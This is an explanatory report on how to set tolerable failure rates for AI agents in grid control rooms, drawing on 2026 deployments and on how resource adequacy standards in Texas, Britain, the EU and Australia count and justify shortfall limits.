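# Setting tolerable failure rates for AI agents in power grids and other critical infrastructure

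## What AI does in grid control rooms and what counts as a failure

A tolerable failure rate is a limit on how often, and how badly, a machine or control system may go wrong before its owner has to change it or take it out of service. Engineers have long set such limits for aircraft controls, reactor protection systems and the relays that protect power lines. Grid companies now have to set them for AI agents, which are systems built on a learned model that choose and carry out a series of actions through software tools, with or without human approval. The right limit depends on which control-room tasks the agent takes over and what happens to the grid if it gets them wrong.

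### How a grid stays in balance

A grid stores almost no electricity in its wires, so generation has to match demand at every moment. Most large generators are heavy spinning machines that turn in step, at a speed that gives 60 hertz (cycles per second) in North America and 50 in Europe and most of Asia. When demand exceeds generation, the difference comes from the machines' kinetic energy, so they all slow down. A surplus speeds them up. Any device plugged into the grid can therefore detect an imbalance by measuring the frequency.

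How fast it moves depends on the spinning mass:

rate of change of frequency = − (60 × lost power) ÷ (2 × H × running capacity)

Here H, the inertia constant, is how many seconds the machines could supply their full output from their stored kinetic energy alone. If a grid with 100 gigawatts of running capacity and an H of 4 seconds suddenly loses 2 gigawatts of generation, its frequency starts to fall from 60 hertz at 0.15 hertz per second. If nothing responded, it would pass 59.5 hertz in a little over three seconds, or in half that time with half the inertia. Solar panels and batteries connect through power electronics and add no spinning mass. *Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (Shamseldein, 2026) argues that, as a result, frequency now moves faster than conventional controls can follow.

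Power grids are controlled in layers. Relays detect a short circuit and open the breakers around it in about a tenth of a second. When frequency falls, governors on the generators let more steam or water into the turbines within seconds. A central program called automatic generation control sends small corrections to selected plants every few seconds to bring the frequency back to its target. In many markets, another program recalculates each plant's output every five minutes.

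People work more slowly. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) runs most of California's grid and, under the name RC West, coordinates reliability for much of the western United States. CAISO's *RC West Summer 2026 Readiness Meeting* (2026) describes how its staff start planning for the next day with a weather review at 09:00. An engineer reviews a simulation of the next day's grid at 19:00, a status report goes out at midnight, and if the outlook is bad, regional calls start at 03:00 or 04:00. In real time, when monitoring tools show that one more failure could set off a cascade, staff have 15 minutes to prove the alarm false or start precautions such as pausing planned maintenance. Once they declare an "insecure operating state", they have 30 minutes to end it.

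If supply falls too far below demand, the grid's frequency drops and relays automatically disconnect blocks of customers, in North America usually starting between 59 and 59.5 hertz. This is called load shedding, and it is meant to keep the rest of the grid running. If it doesn't shed enough demand, generators disconnect to protect their turbines, which deepens the shortage and can cause a blackout. Voltage can fail separately and locally. It sags where lines carry too much power, and motors then draw more current, which lowers it further. Overloads can also spread, because when a line trips, its power shifts immediately to neighbouring lines. CAISO considers the grid insecure if a possible cascade would spread beyond one transmission operator's area, cut off 1,000 megawatts of demand or take out 2,000 megawatts of generation.

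### Adequacy and security

Customers can lose power through a failure of resource adequacy or of operating security. Resource adequacy means having enough generation and other resources to meet demand, and planners assess it by simulating many possible years. Operating security is the running grid's ability to survive sudden disturbances without losing control or shedding load (cutting off customers) in an unplanned way. A grid with plenty of power plants can still collapse after a badly timed line fault. When there are too few plants to meet demand, operators can keep the grid secure by shedding load in an orderly way.

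RC West had a mild example of each in the summer of 2025, when demand across its territory peaked at about 125,000 megawatts. One balancing authority (the body that matches supply and demand within an area) ran short of supply because plants had broken down or could run only at reduced output. It reached the highest emergency level, at which it can no longer maintain its minimum reserves. In August, fires in Utah forced several transmission lines out of service, and operators had to reroute power and shed some load even though the problem was with transmission.

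An AI agent can reduce the available power supply by approving maintenance at too many plants in the same week, or threaten the grid's security within seconds by opening the wrong line. A limit on the agent has to specify which kind of harm it covers.

### Fixed automation and AI agents

Most of the machinery described so far has run without human approval for decades, so autonomy as such is nothing new to a control room. What sets the older equipment apart is that engineers wrote down in advance what it will do. Automatic generation control computes a single number, the area control error:

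ACE = (actual exports − scheduled exports) − 10 × B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

B is a negative constant for the area, measured in megawatts per tenth of a hertz. Anyone with the same readings will calculate the same error. For example, if exports are on schedule, B is −100 and frequency is 59.95 hertz, the error is −50 megawatts and the program signals plants to generate 50 megawatts more.

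Fixed rules can still cause harm, but operators can anticipate it. The western grid has a scheme that splits the system if the main tie between California and Oregon separates. Engineers meant it for rare combinations of failures that nobody plans for. When a single credible failure would trigger the scheme, RC West's rule is that staff must disable it in good time. They can follow that rule only because they know exactly what triggers the scheme.

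An agent may have no such list of triggers. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from traditional automation by their ability to create new sequences of actions, use outside tools and adjust their tactics while running. An agent repeatedly reads the state of the system, reasons about it, acts and records the result. Errors can build up from one cycle to the next, and some actions cannot be undone.

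The case for accepting this rests on complexity and speed. *Semantic Reasoning Meets Numerical Precision* (Zhang, 2025) proposes language-model agents because rule-based systems often struggle with the scale and changeability of modern networks. When the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2026) announced a partnership with Amazon in July, it pointed to data centres, whose demand can jump within tens of milliseconds, too fast for any person to respond. Speed is a good reason for some kind of automation, which relays and governors already provide, but it doesn't settle whether a learned model should do the job.

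### Deployments in 2026

The best-documented agents in a working control centre are CAISO's. Owners of plants and lines need permission to take equipment out of service, and RC West receives more than 500 new requests a day for generation and 200 for transmission. Reviewing them takes analysts about 40 hours for each day of outages. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (Khuhro, 2026) describes the agents that now help. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, the vendor that built them with CAISO. One agent writes a nightly report that flags anomalies, another answers questions about procedures and cites its sources, and a third watches critical outages and raises alerts. The nightly run covers more than 500 requests in under eight minutes. The system advises reviewers, who make the final decisions.

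Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* describes the mechanism in more detail. One agent checks the free-text notes on each outage request against CAISO's own dictionary of operational terms and flags discrepancies. Others compare the request with past outages by equipment, location and procedure. CAISO's chief executive still called the project a pilot in *ISO 2025 Year in Review* (Mainzer, 2025), but it was in production by 2026. The team's first measure of success was reviewers' time, and the results Khuhro reports are also mostly in minutes and seconds. When an audience of engineers asked how to test for critical events that a model misses, the panel recommended comparison with classical methods and a human as a second line of defence, but gave no miss rate.

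Other control-room tools also only give advice. CAISO is testing one that monitors each area's capacity for the next day. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, uses machine learning to forecast battery charge and large flexible loads, and sees language models as a possible aid to operators (*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, 2025). China Daily (2025) reported that a "virtual chief dispatcher" called Qihang in the Chinese city of Jiaxing helped a human dispatcher deal with a tripped circuit hours after a typhoon made landfall.

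The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body that works with utilities, showed several applications in its *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026). Its aLLarMa program answers plain-English questions about grid alarms and has begun to suggest basic actions, and Watt the Forecast displays weather for grid staff. Raphson does more on its own. After an engineer approves a scope of work, its agents set up simulations, repair simple modelling faults and write the report. The agents work on study files, but their mistakes could reach the grid if an engineer copies a wrong relay setting from the study into the field, where it would go unnoticed until the next fault.

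US federal money is going mainly into research. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) lists 278 awards for AI across all of the department's sciences, including work on the grid. PNNL (2026) said in February that, in a separate project, nine national laboratories will build a platform to support grid operators in real time, which operators will test once the laboratories have trained it. Brookhaven Lab leads a $14 million effort to simulate a billion planning scenarios in 24 hours. These projects advise operators or run simulations, whereas Sandia, another national laboratory, has built an AI voltage controller that sends commands to real inverters and batteries, though these are connected to a simulated grid.

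Unlike these American systems, a Chinese dispatch agent sends commands to equipment on a live grid. The agent, trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), is being piloted on the local distribution network in Xinchang County, Zhejiang. On 12 June 2026, as solar output surged, it ordered hydropower units to stop and changed the operating mode of two 35-kilovolt and three 10-kilovolt lines, which ended a reverse flow of power, according to Xinhua's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026). These are low voltages by grid standards, and a mistake there would probably stay local. A single success is not enough to estimate a failure rate.

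Xinhua's *China leverages AI to accelerate power sector's intelligent transformation* (2026) describes a larger case, a platform that "handles" forecasting, dispatch and market trading for a 10-gigawatt hydro, wind and solar base in Sichuan. This case is harder to classify because "handles" could mean anything from drafting a schedule for a person to sign to setting the output of turbines.

### Degrees of autonomy

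EPRI's *SAFERai*, an initiative to build a risk framework for AI in the electric sector, lists four degrees of autonomy: advisory systems, supervised action, guarded autonomy and exceptional autonomous use. Judging by these names, an advisory system recommends and a person does the rest, as at CAISO. Under supervised action, the agent would prepare a switching order and carry it out after someone approves. Guarded autonomy suggests an agent that acts alone within limits it cannot change, and the word "exceptional" suggests that EPRI wants anything freer to stay rare. According to Xinhua, the Xinchang agent responded "instantly", which leaves little time for an approval step and puts it at guarded autonomy or beyond.

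EPRI asks for stronger safeguards as the consequences of an error grow and as the agent gains more system access, operational reach, or write authority (permission to change settings or send commands rather than only read data). *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025) similarly suggests that high-consequence actions such as autonomous protection may need fallback and manual modes, while customer energy reports can tolerate more automation. A tolerable failure rate therefore depends on how a model is used, because the same wrong conclusion about a line would produce a bad paragraph in a nightly report at CAISO but open a breaker in Xinchang.

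### Four kinds of failure

Al-Refai and colleagues define reliability partly as keeping failure rates compatible with what the deployment requires. This definition is sound, but nobody can check whether an agent meets it until someone specifies what to count. An agent can fail in at least four ways, and each has its own natural denominator.

| Failure | Example | Natural unit | To get a yearly figure, multiply by |
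|---|---|---|---|
| No action when needed | An overload appears and the agent does nothing | Probability per demand | Demands per year |
| Harmful wrong action | The agent opens a healthy line | Probability per decision, or rate per hour under continuous control | Decisions or running hours per year |
| Late action | The right remedy arrives after 40 minutes against a limit of 30 | Probability per demand of missing a stated deadline | Demands per year |
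| Misleading advice | The agent passes two outages that conflict | Probability per recommendation | Recommendations per year, and the share that people follow |

A "demand" here is an occasion when the grid needs the agent to act. An agent might face a dozen demands in a year while making a hundred thousand routine decisions, so dividing its missed actions by its decisions would give a tiny failure rate even if it missed every demand. Setting an agent to act on weaker evidence will usually reduce missed actions but add wrong ones, so a designer could meet a limit on only one of them by allowing more of the other. Lateness has to be measured against a deadline, which may be seconds for frequency, 30 minutes for an insecure state, or the three hours that PNNL says operators can have for some market decisions.

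### Converting between units

Harm to customers adds up over each year, so a specification has to relate these units to one another. The following figures are invented to show the arithmetic.

Suppose an agent must respond to 12 overloads a year and fails to act in 1% of cases. It then misses 12 × 0.01 = 0.12 overloads a year, or about one every eight years. If it also acts too late in 2% of the cases where it does act, the chance of failure per overload rises to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02, or nearly 3%, which is about one failure every three years.

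The number of harmful actions per year depends on how often an agent makes decisions. An agent that decides every five minutes makes 105,120 decisions a year, so a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful action each time gives roughly one every ten years. If it decides every four seconds, as automatic generation control might, the same chance gives almost eight a year. At that pace successive decisions are hardly independent, since one bad sensor reading can spoil hundreds in a row. It makes more sense to count episodes of harmful action per hour of operation and multiply by the 8,760 hours in a year. A rate of 0.00001 episodes per hour comes to about 0.09 per year.

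Unnoticed faults also turn hourly failure rates into failures on demand. An agent that waits for emergencies may have lost its data feed weeks before one occurs. If such faults occur at a rate of λ per hour and stay hidden until the next test, with tests every T hours, each fault disables the agent for half a test interval on average. The agent's probability of failure on demand is then about λT/2, provided λT is small. With λ at 0.00001, the same agent has a 0.4% probability of failure on demand if tested monthly and 4.4% if tested yearly.

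If events arrive independently and at a steady rate of r per year, the chance of at least one in t years is 1 − e^(−rt). A harmful action expected once in ten years has a 63% chance of happening within ten years.

Measuring failure needs the most care when an agent gives advice. At 500 outage requests a night, as at CAISO, an agent would check 182,500 requests a year. If 1% of them hide a real conflict, there are 1,825 conflicts a year, and an agent that overlooks 5% of those misses about 91. Its miss rate should be measured against the number of real conflicts. Measured against all requests, the rate would be 0.05%, but even an agent that never flagged anything would miss only 1%. If reviewers then catch nine in ten of the conflicts the agent overlooked, about nine a year enter the schedule.

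All these products are valid only if the failure probability was measured under the conditions in which the demand arises. RC West's problems in 2025 coincided with wildfires and plant breakdowns. A failure rate measured on quiet spring nights may be far too low for an August afternoon when lines are already out of service.

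## How adequacy standards count frequency, duration and size of shortfalls

Grid planners had to set limits on rare failures of very different sizes long before AI agents existed. To judge resource adequacy, they count the shortfalls in simulations and compare the average with a fixed limit. Most North American planners count only the days on which a shortfall occurs. That count doesn't measure how long the power is off or how many customers lose it, and Texas has recently added limits on both.

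### How an adequacy study works

A typical adequacy study tests the grid that planners expect in a given year, in four steps:

1. Planners take the weather of a past year and work out, hour by hour, what demand, wind output and solar output it would produce on the grid they are studying.
2. A program draws random breakdowns for each power plant, based on past records, and a repair time for each breakdown.
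3. For every hour, the program compares demand with the supply still available, including any charge left in batteries. If demand is higher, it records a shortfall in megawatts.
4. It repeats the run with other weather years and other breakdowns until it has thousands of simulated years.

ERCOT (2026) describes the model of this kind that it uses for Texas in an explainer from April. Simpler studies compare supply with demand only at the peak, according to the National Laboratory of the Rockies' *Resource Adequacy Background*. That shortcut works badly on a grid with a lot of solar power. Texas RE's *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* puts the greatest summer risk in Texas at about 9 p.m. and finds no deficit on summer afternoons, when demand traditionally peaks.

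If the study produces N simulated years, all equally likely, the usual measures are:

loss of load expectation (LOLE), in days per year = days with any shortfall ÷ N

loss of load hours (LOLH), per year = hours with any shortfall ÷ N

loss of load events (LOLEv), per year = unbroken runs of shortfall hours ÷ N

expected unserved energy (EUE), in megawatt-hours per year = sum of all hourly shortfalls ÷ N

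An hour in which supply falls 300 megawatts short adds 300 megawatt-hours to the sum used to calculate expected unserved energy (EUE). Dividing EUE by the year's total demand gives normalised EUE, which can be compared across grids of different sizes. If planners think some weather years are more likely than others, they give each simulated year its own weight instead of weighting all N years equally at 1/N.

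The usual North American limit is a loss of load expectation (LOLE) of 0.1 days a year, or "one day in ten years". It allows an average of one shortfall day per ten simulated years, and a day counts the same whether customers lose power for 15 minutes or 24 hours.

### Equal scores for unequal blackouts

Suppose two power systems each have one shortfall in ten years. System A falls short by 500 megawatts for two hours, and System B falls short by 10,000 megawatts for 20 hours within a single day. A's customers go without 1,000 megawatt-hours, and B's go without 200,000.

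| Measure, per year | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| LOLE (days) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Loss of load events | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Loss of load hours | 0.2 | 2 |
| EUE (megawatt-hours) | 100 | 20,000 |

Both systems just meet the usual limit, although B leaves 200 times as much demand unserved. Counting hours shows a tenfold difference but does not measure the size of the shortfall.

Real shortages vary just as widely. *New Resource Adequacy Criteria for the Energy Transition* (Stenclik, 2024), written for a task force of the nonprofit Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG), compares three American cases.

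| | California, August 2020 | Texas, February 2021 | Southeast, December 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Events | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Hours | 6 | 71 | 7 |
| Unserved energy (megawatt-hours) | 2,700 | 990,000 | 40,000 |
| Largest shortfall (megawatts) | 1,072 | over 20,000 | 5,400 |

The Texas winter storm caused shortfalls on twice as many days as California's heat wave, but it left more than 360 times as much energy unserved.

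The choice of measure also affects what planners buy. In one preliminary simulation of the PJM grid in the eastern United States, 67% of shortfall days fell in summer, but 68% of the unserved energy fell in winter. Planners who counted only shortfall days would favour resources that help on summer evenings and could leave the larger winter shortages in place.

### Why one day in ten years is not 2.4 hours a year

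Many planners have converted one day in ten years into 24 hours in ten years, or 2.4 hours a year. *Clarifying the Interpretation and Use of the LOLE Resource Adequacy Metric* (Stephen, Tindemans and colleagues, 2022) was written on behalf of a working group of the engineering association IEEE to correct this. It explains that LOLE counts the periods in which any shortfall happens, not how long the shortfalls last.

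The daily limit allows, on average, one shortfall day in ten years, whether that day has one bad hour or 24. The supposedly equivalent hourly limit allows an average of 24 shortfall hours in ten years, which could be one hour on each of 24 different days. The hourly limit is therefore looser unless every shortfall fills a whole day, in which case the two limits require the same reliability.

The correct conversion is:

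LOLH = LOLE in days × average number of shortfall hours on a shortfall day

That average differs between grids and changes as their equipment changes, so planners have to simulate the grid to find it. It is two hours for System A and 20 for System B. Stenclik estimates that if shortfalls last one to three hours, one day in ten years equals 0.1 to 0.3 hours a year. Belgium, France and Great Britain allow three hours a year, at least ten times as much by that estimate.

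The number of days with a shortfall can differ from the number of shortfall events. A shortfall that runs past midnight is one event on two days, and two separate shortfalls can fall on the same day. Britain's limit is three hours a year, but its studies use half-hour periods, so it is unclear whether the limit means three hours containing a shortfall or six such half-hours. "LOLE" usually means days in North America and hours in Europe. Stephen and colleagues recommend always stating both the period counted and the span of time it covers. They also call the one-in-ten figure arbitrary.

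### What unserved energy adds

Australia's main electricity market limits unserved energy to 0.002% of demand in each region. On a grid that uses 100 million megawatt-hours a year, that allows 2,000 megawatt-hours. An energy limit is also easy to convert into money. For planning, the Texas commission values each lost megawatt-hour at $35,000. At that price, System A's shortfalls would cost $3.5 million a year and System B's would cost $700 million. A flat price probably understates the difference between the two systems because, as Stenclik stresses, damage grows faster than the length and size of an outage.

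Batteries strengthen the case for measuring energy. When a shortage will outlast the stored charge, operators can use the batteries immediately or spread their output to reduce the maximum shortfall. Stenclik reports a simulation of both approaches on a future Texas grid. Using the batteries immediately gave 0.08 shortfall days and 0.23 shortfall hours a year, with a maximum shortfall of 9 gigawatts. Spreading their output gave 0.11 days and 0.56 hours, but cut the maximum to 4.3 gigawatts. EUE was 725 megawatt-hours a year in both cases, because the batteries held the same energy going into each event. The same equipment would therefore pass the 0.1-day limit if operators used the batteries immediately, but fail it if they spread the output to reduce the maximum shortfall.

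EUE is still an average, so a hundred shortfalls of 1,000 megawatt-hours score the same as one of 100,000. Customers and politicians may also lose patience with small, frequent cuts that barely raise EUE. For both reasons, Stenclik recommends using EUE alongside LOLE.

### Measuring the worst years

Averaging over thousands of mostly uneventful simulated years obscures rare disasters. Planners can find them by sorting the years from best to worst and looking at the worst ones, called the tail.

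Suppose that in 1,000 simulated years, 900 have no shortfall, 80 have 1,000 megawatt-hours unserved, 15 have 10,000, and five have 200,000. The EUE is 1,230 megawatt-hours. A common tail measure, the 97.5th percentile, is the shortfall in the mildest of the worst 25 years, which here is 1,000 megawatt-hours. The average across those 25 years, called the conditional value at risk (CVaR), is 46,200 megawatt-hours.

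If the five worst years became twice as bad, the CVaR would rise to 86,200 but the percentile would still be 1,000, because a percentile limits only how often a grid may pass a certain point and doesn't measure how far past it the grid goes.

The provisional standard of the Northwest Power and Conservation Council, which plans for the Pacific Northwest, limits how often shortfalls occur and sets 97.5th-percentile limits on their duration, the size of the shortfall in the worst hour, and the year's total unserved energy. Australia has considered adding a limit based on conditional value at risk (CVaR), and in the meantime has tightened its limit on expected unserved energy (EUE).

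CVaR depends heavily on how modellers treat a handful of extreme winters. In the example, five years out of 1,000 supply 87% of it. Stenclik accepts that data on such events is often too sparse to give a reliable probability, and suggests using stress tests alongside the statistics. In a stress test, planners choose a particular cold snap or windless week and check whether the grid could meet demand, without estimating how likely that event is. Tri-State, a Colorado utility, already requires its plans to meet the one-day-in-ten-years standard and to stay within limits on shortfall hours and unserved energy during simulated extreme weather.

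### The three-part Texas standard

The Texas legislature ordered a reliability standard in 2021, the year of the February storm, and the Public Utility Commission of Texas adopted one in September 2024. The commission's *Reliability Standard for the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) Region* sets three limits, and the simulated grid has to meet all of them.

| Criterion | Limit | Share of simulations that may exceed it |
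|---|---|---|
| Frequency | At most 0.1 events a year, or one in ten years on average | Does not apply, because the limit is on an average |
| Duration | Every event shorter than 12 hours | 1% |
| Magnitude | Load shed in the worst hour below the maximum that operators can safely rotate | 1% |

Operators rotate an outage by cutting off one group of customers for a while, then reconnecting them and cutting off another. If the shortage is larger than the load they can rotate, some people stay without power until it ends, which can kill them in freezing weather. ERCOT (2026) proposed a size limit of 13,988 megawatts for this year. A repeat of the 2021 storm, at 71 hours and more than 20,000 megawatts, would far exceed both the duration and size limits. It would count only once toward the frequency limit, because the Texas rule counts events, even though it calls that limit "loss of load expectation".

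The 1% allowance, which the rule calls an exceedance tolerance, is a share of simulations. If ERCOT simulates 10,000 years, up to 100 of them may contain an event of 12 hours or more. A grid right at the frequency limit would have about 1,000 events in those 10,000 years, so roughly one event in ten could exceed the duration limit. A separate allowance of 100 years applies to the magnitude limit. The tolerance doesn't limit how long or how large the events in those years can be, so a grid could pass with 100 week-long blackouts in the 10,000 simulated years.

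ERCOT says the extra criteria are needed because an average such as LOLE can't isolate the risk of an extreme event such as a multi-day winter outage. The commission doesn't explain in the rule why it allows exceptions, but there is a good statistical reason. Without them, a single freak result would make the whole grid fail the standard, and the more years ERCOT simulated, the more likely it would be to find one. ERCOT's explainer omits the exceptions and describes both severity limits as maximums across all simulated outcomes, which would be a much stricter standard than the one the commission adopted.

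The assessment must also report expected unserved energy (EUE), but the rule sets no limit on it. If the system fails the standard, no one is required to build a power plant. ERCOT has to propose market changes with their expected costs, an independent monitor reviews them, and the commission decides whether to act.

### The first assessment

The rule requires ERCOT to assess both the current grid and the grid three years ahead, starting in 2026. The grid did poorly in a trial run in January. ERCOT's *February 2025 Update to WMS* (2026) estimates that the 2026 grid would need another 15 gigawatts of "perfect capacity", meaning hypothetical plants that never break down, to meet all three criteria. For scale, demand in May peaked at just under 78 gigawatts.

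The official reliability assessment has been delayed. ERCOT's required method for forecasting long-term demand, which counts data centres that may never open, produced a figure of about 368 gigawatts that few people in the industry believed. In June, the commission ordered a forecast based on better-documented projects, and ERCOT (2026) said this would delay the assessment. According to ERCOT's *July 2026 Update to WMS* (2026), staff were still working on a new schedule and list of assumptions. The assessment had still not appeared by late August, when Walton (2026) reported in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* that a pause on connecting new data centres could also affect it.

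Several of the disputed assumptions could change the result. ERCOT proposed giving recent weather years more weight, which lowers the LOLE because the severe winters of 1983 and 1989 then count for less. Nine of the 11 organisations that responded opposed its method. ERCOT had also assumed that the state's winter-proofing rules prevent 85% of weather-related plant outages, and it proposed lowering that figure for extreme temperatures. Seven of 12 organisations objected, and some thought 85% was already too low. The tail limits are especially sensitive to these assumptions because extreme weather causes the events they are meant to limit.

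### Are several criteria worth the cost?

A grid that has to meet several criteria needs enough capacity for the strictest one, so adding a criterion can raise the cost but never lower it. Based on its trial, ERCOT provisionally raised its benchmark reserve margin (spare capacity above expected peak demand) from 13.75% to 22% in summer and 20% in winter. On a grid with a 100-gigawatt summer peak, that would mean about 8 gigawatts more capacity. It is unclear how much of this increase comes from the two severity limits, because the 15-gigawatt estimate covers all three criteria together.

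Supporters reply that the extra tests only cost money when they reveal a risk that the old one missed. Batteries make such missed risks more likely, because they can prevent most short shortfalls, which lowers the LOLE, while the long winter shortages that remain can be very large. ESIG informally polled more than 175 specialists and other interested people, and found that 73% thought a new criterion was justified and 75% preferred a combination of measures. The poll mostly reached people who already attend ESIG and IEEE meetings, so it is weak evidence of what the wider industry thinks.

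Regulators also have little experience in choosing thresholds for unserved energy or the tail, and three arbitrary limits are not obviously better than one. They could instead combine the measures into a single weighted score. *Future-proofed resource adequacy metrics* (Brito-Pereira, Bruninx and colleagues, 2025) uses simulations to compare which plants a market would build under each design. A weighted score lets a grid offset a bad tail with very few small shortfalls, which separate limits prevent. When the worst outcome is a multi-day blackout in freezing weather, separate limits seem the safer choice, provided the regulator publishes what each one costs.

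### Severity limits for a controller

A limit on an AI agent has the same weakness if it counts only failures. Suppose two agents each take one harmful wrong action in ten years. The first cuts off 50 megawatts for an hour, and the second cuts off 5,000 megawatts for ten hours. Both have a failure rate of 0.1 a year, but the second leaves 1,000 times as much energy unserved. A limit on the failure rate alone also gives a designer no reason to prefer an agent whose failures are smaller or shorter.

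A specification could copy the Texas form by setting separate limits, each with a stated tolerance, on how often the agent causes load shedding, how long the outages last and how large they are. The numbers would have to be set specifically for the agent, because ERCOT's standard covers supply shortages and is not designed to capture line outages. A blackout that an agent caused by opening the wrong line would not count toward ERCOT's limits.

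Checking such limits would also be harder. Adequacy modellers can sample from decades of data on weather and plant breakdowns, yet the Texas dispute shows how much they still disagree about the extremes. A new agent has no comparable history, and the harm from any one mistake depends on the state of the grid at the time.

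## How electricity regulators chose their reliability targets

North American planners allow electricity supply to fall short of demand on no more than one day in ten years. They inherited this limit from engineers who had settled on it by the 1960s without publishing a reason. Britain, the European Union and Australia calculate their limits by comparing the cost of another power plant with the harm that outages do to customers. Someone choosing a limit for an AI agent could follow either example.

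### The origin of one day in ten years

Engineers became interested in using probability to plan spare generating capacity around 1933, but they published little until the American Institute of Electrical Engineers held a session on the subject in Chicago in 1947. In *Early History on the Application of Probability Methods in the Evaluation*, Billinton and Chu reviewed the papers from that session and the years after it, noting whether each gave a target and a reason for it.

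In 1947, G. Calabrese presented a method that planners still use. The planner first builds a table, one plant at a time, showing how likely each amount of generation is to be out of service. For each day, the planner reads off the probability that breakdowns will leave too little capacity for the day's highest demand. Adding up those probabilities over the year gives the expected number of shortfall days.

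Early users did this by hand or with desk calculators. To save work, they took only the peak hour of each working weekday, which the consultant Michael Milligan puts at about 254 hours a year, or 3% of all hours. That is why the target is expressed in days. With 254 peaks a year, one day in ten years means a shortfall probability of about 0.0004 at each peak. Calabrese illustrated his method with daily probabilities of 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001, or one shortfall in roughly 4, 39 and 390 years, but he didn't recommend any of them.

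Other authors did suggest figures, or at least used them as examples:

| Year | Author | Average interval between shortfalls |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | Seelye | 20, 30 or 50 years |
| 1947 | Loane and Watchorn | 27 to 88 years |
| 1950 | Calabrese | 50 years, after lowering the voltage to reduce demand |
| 1950 | Steinberg | 7 years |
| 1950 | Watchorn | 8 to 10 years |
| 1951 | Stranrud | 14.6 years |
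| 1957 | Kirchmayer and colleagues | About 10 years |

C. W. Watchorn did the most to promote the target of one day in ten years. In 1947, he and Loane implied that one day in 8.66 years would be undesirable. In 1950, he used the same figure in an example and called one day in eight to ten years reasonable. He began his recommendation with "It is believed". Billinton and Chu found no justification for it in any of his papers.

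His change of mind may partly reflect a change in what he was measuring, because his 1950 figure was for studies that allow for errors in forecasting demand. Allowing for those errors raises the calculated risk of the same grid, so a looser target that includes them could require as much capacity as a stricter target that leaves them out.

Several of these engineers wanted a better basis for the target. The four papers of 1947 left the choice of target to personal judgement and local conditions. Stranrud said that the choice for each system should take into account the cost of reserves and the consequences of dropping load. In 1957, Kirchmayer and his colleagues asked for a standard that balanced the economic loss from failures against the cost of service. Watchorn replied that one day in ten years came fairly close to such a standard, again without showing why. By 1960 he called that target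 generally accepted, though he thought the "tremendous advantage of money saving" might justify breaking with tradition.

After 1960, most papers used one day in ten years as a standard, and the members of the grid operator PJM approved it in the early 1970s. Rocha Garrido (2022) says in a PJM training presentation, *Other Resource Adequacy Reliability Metrics*, that the standard's supporters justified it mainly on numerical grounds, probably because computers were limited at the time. Stephen and colleagues call the figure arbitrary and observe that early work stressed the balance of costs and benefits, while later users tended to take the target as given.

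### Comparing outages with the cost of a power plant

The economic method starts with a grid whose supply falls short for h hours in an average year. One more megawatt of capacity would supply one more megawatt-hour in each of those hours, so it would save h megawatt-hours a year. If customers lose V pounds for every megawatt-hour they go without, the extra capacity is worth h × V a year to them. Building it pays as long as h × V is more than its yearly cost. The best stopping point is where the two are equal:

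permitted shortfall hours per year = yearly cost of one megawatt of new capacity ÷ value of one lost megawatt-hour

The top figure, which economists call the cost of new entry, is the yearly income that the cheapest new plant needs to cover its costs over its lifetime. The bottom figure is the value of lost load.

The UK government's *Reliability Standard Methodology* (2013) applies this formula to Great Britain. The cheapest new plant was a large gas turbine with a 25-year life, whose investors would need a 7.5% return. It would cost £47,177 per megawatt each year. (The text misprints the unit as "MWh", but the table correctly gives £47.18 per kilowatt.) Officials put the value of lost load at £16,940 per megawatt-hour:

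47,177 ÷ 16,940 = 2.785 hours, or 2 hours, 47 minutes and 6 seconds

They rounded this to three hours because they considered the inputs too uncertain for anything more precise. Their low and high estimates show how uncertain:

| Value of lost load (per megawatt-hour) | Plant cost £31.89 per kilowatt | Plant cost £47.18 per kilowatt | Plant cost £66.21 per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| £35,490 | 0.90 hours | 1.33 hours | 1.87 hours |
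| £16,940 | 1.88 hours | 2.78 hours | 3.91 hours |
| £10,290 | 3.10 hours | 4.59 hours | 6.43 hours |

The strictest result is about seven times as strict as the loosest. The calculation also treats fuel costs as negligible and assumes the plant earns nothing from selling electricity.

The European Union adopted the same approach in 2020, when its energy regulators' agency, ACER, issued Decision 23-2020. The decision prescribes a standard in hours per year, calculated from the value of lost load and the cost of new entry. National targets already differed in 2013, when France aimed for three hours, the Netherlands for four and Ireland for eight. They still vary, although a document published by ACER (2026) uses three hours as the reference standard for several member states. A study commissioned by ACER (2024) found that countries apply the method inconsistently and incompletely, especially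 when they estimate the value of lost load.

### Australia's review of its standard

Australia's limit of 0.002% unserved energy equals about ten minutes without power per customer per year on average. A panel with members from consumer groups, generators and networks reviews the limit every four years. In the Australian Energy Market Commission's *2026 Reliability Standard and Settings Review*, the panel recommends relaxing the limit to 0.003%, or about 16 minutes, from July 2028 to June 2032. The panel compares this change to half the population having five hours of rotating outages once in ten years instead of three.

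Because the Australian standard measures energy, the panel needed simulations rather than a simple division. Its modellers simulated the grid with different amounts of new capacity and looked for the lowest combined cost of capacity and remaining outages. Since the previous review in 2022, gas turbines had become more expensive and the value that customers place on reliability had fallen by an average of 18%, according to the AEMC. Each change makes it worthwhile to accept more outages.

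The panel also had to consider investors, because plants that run for only a few hours a year depend on very high prices in those hours, and Australia caps the price. Keeping the 0.002% standard would have required a higher cap than the panel thought was justified by the value customers place on reliability, so it preferred to relax the standard and leave the cap unchanged.

Total costs were nearly flat between 0.002% and 0.0035%, so the modelling did not identify one clear answer. The earlier draft from the AEMC (2025) gave a range of 0.002% to 0.004%. The market operator and several generators wanted to keep 0.002%, citing stability or volatile data. Shell and consumer representatives said costs were lowest between 0.004% and 0.0045%.

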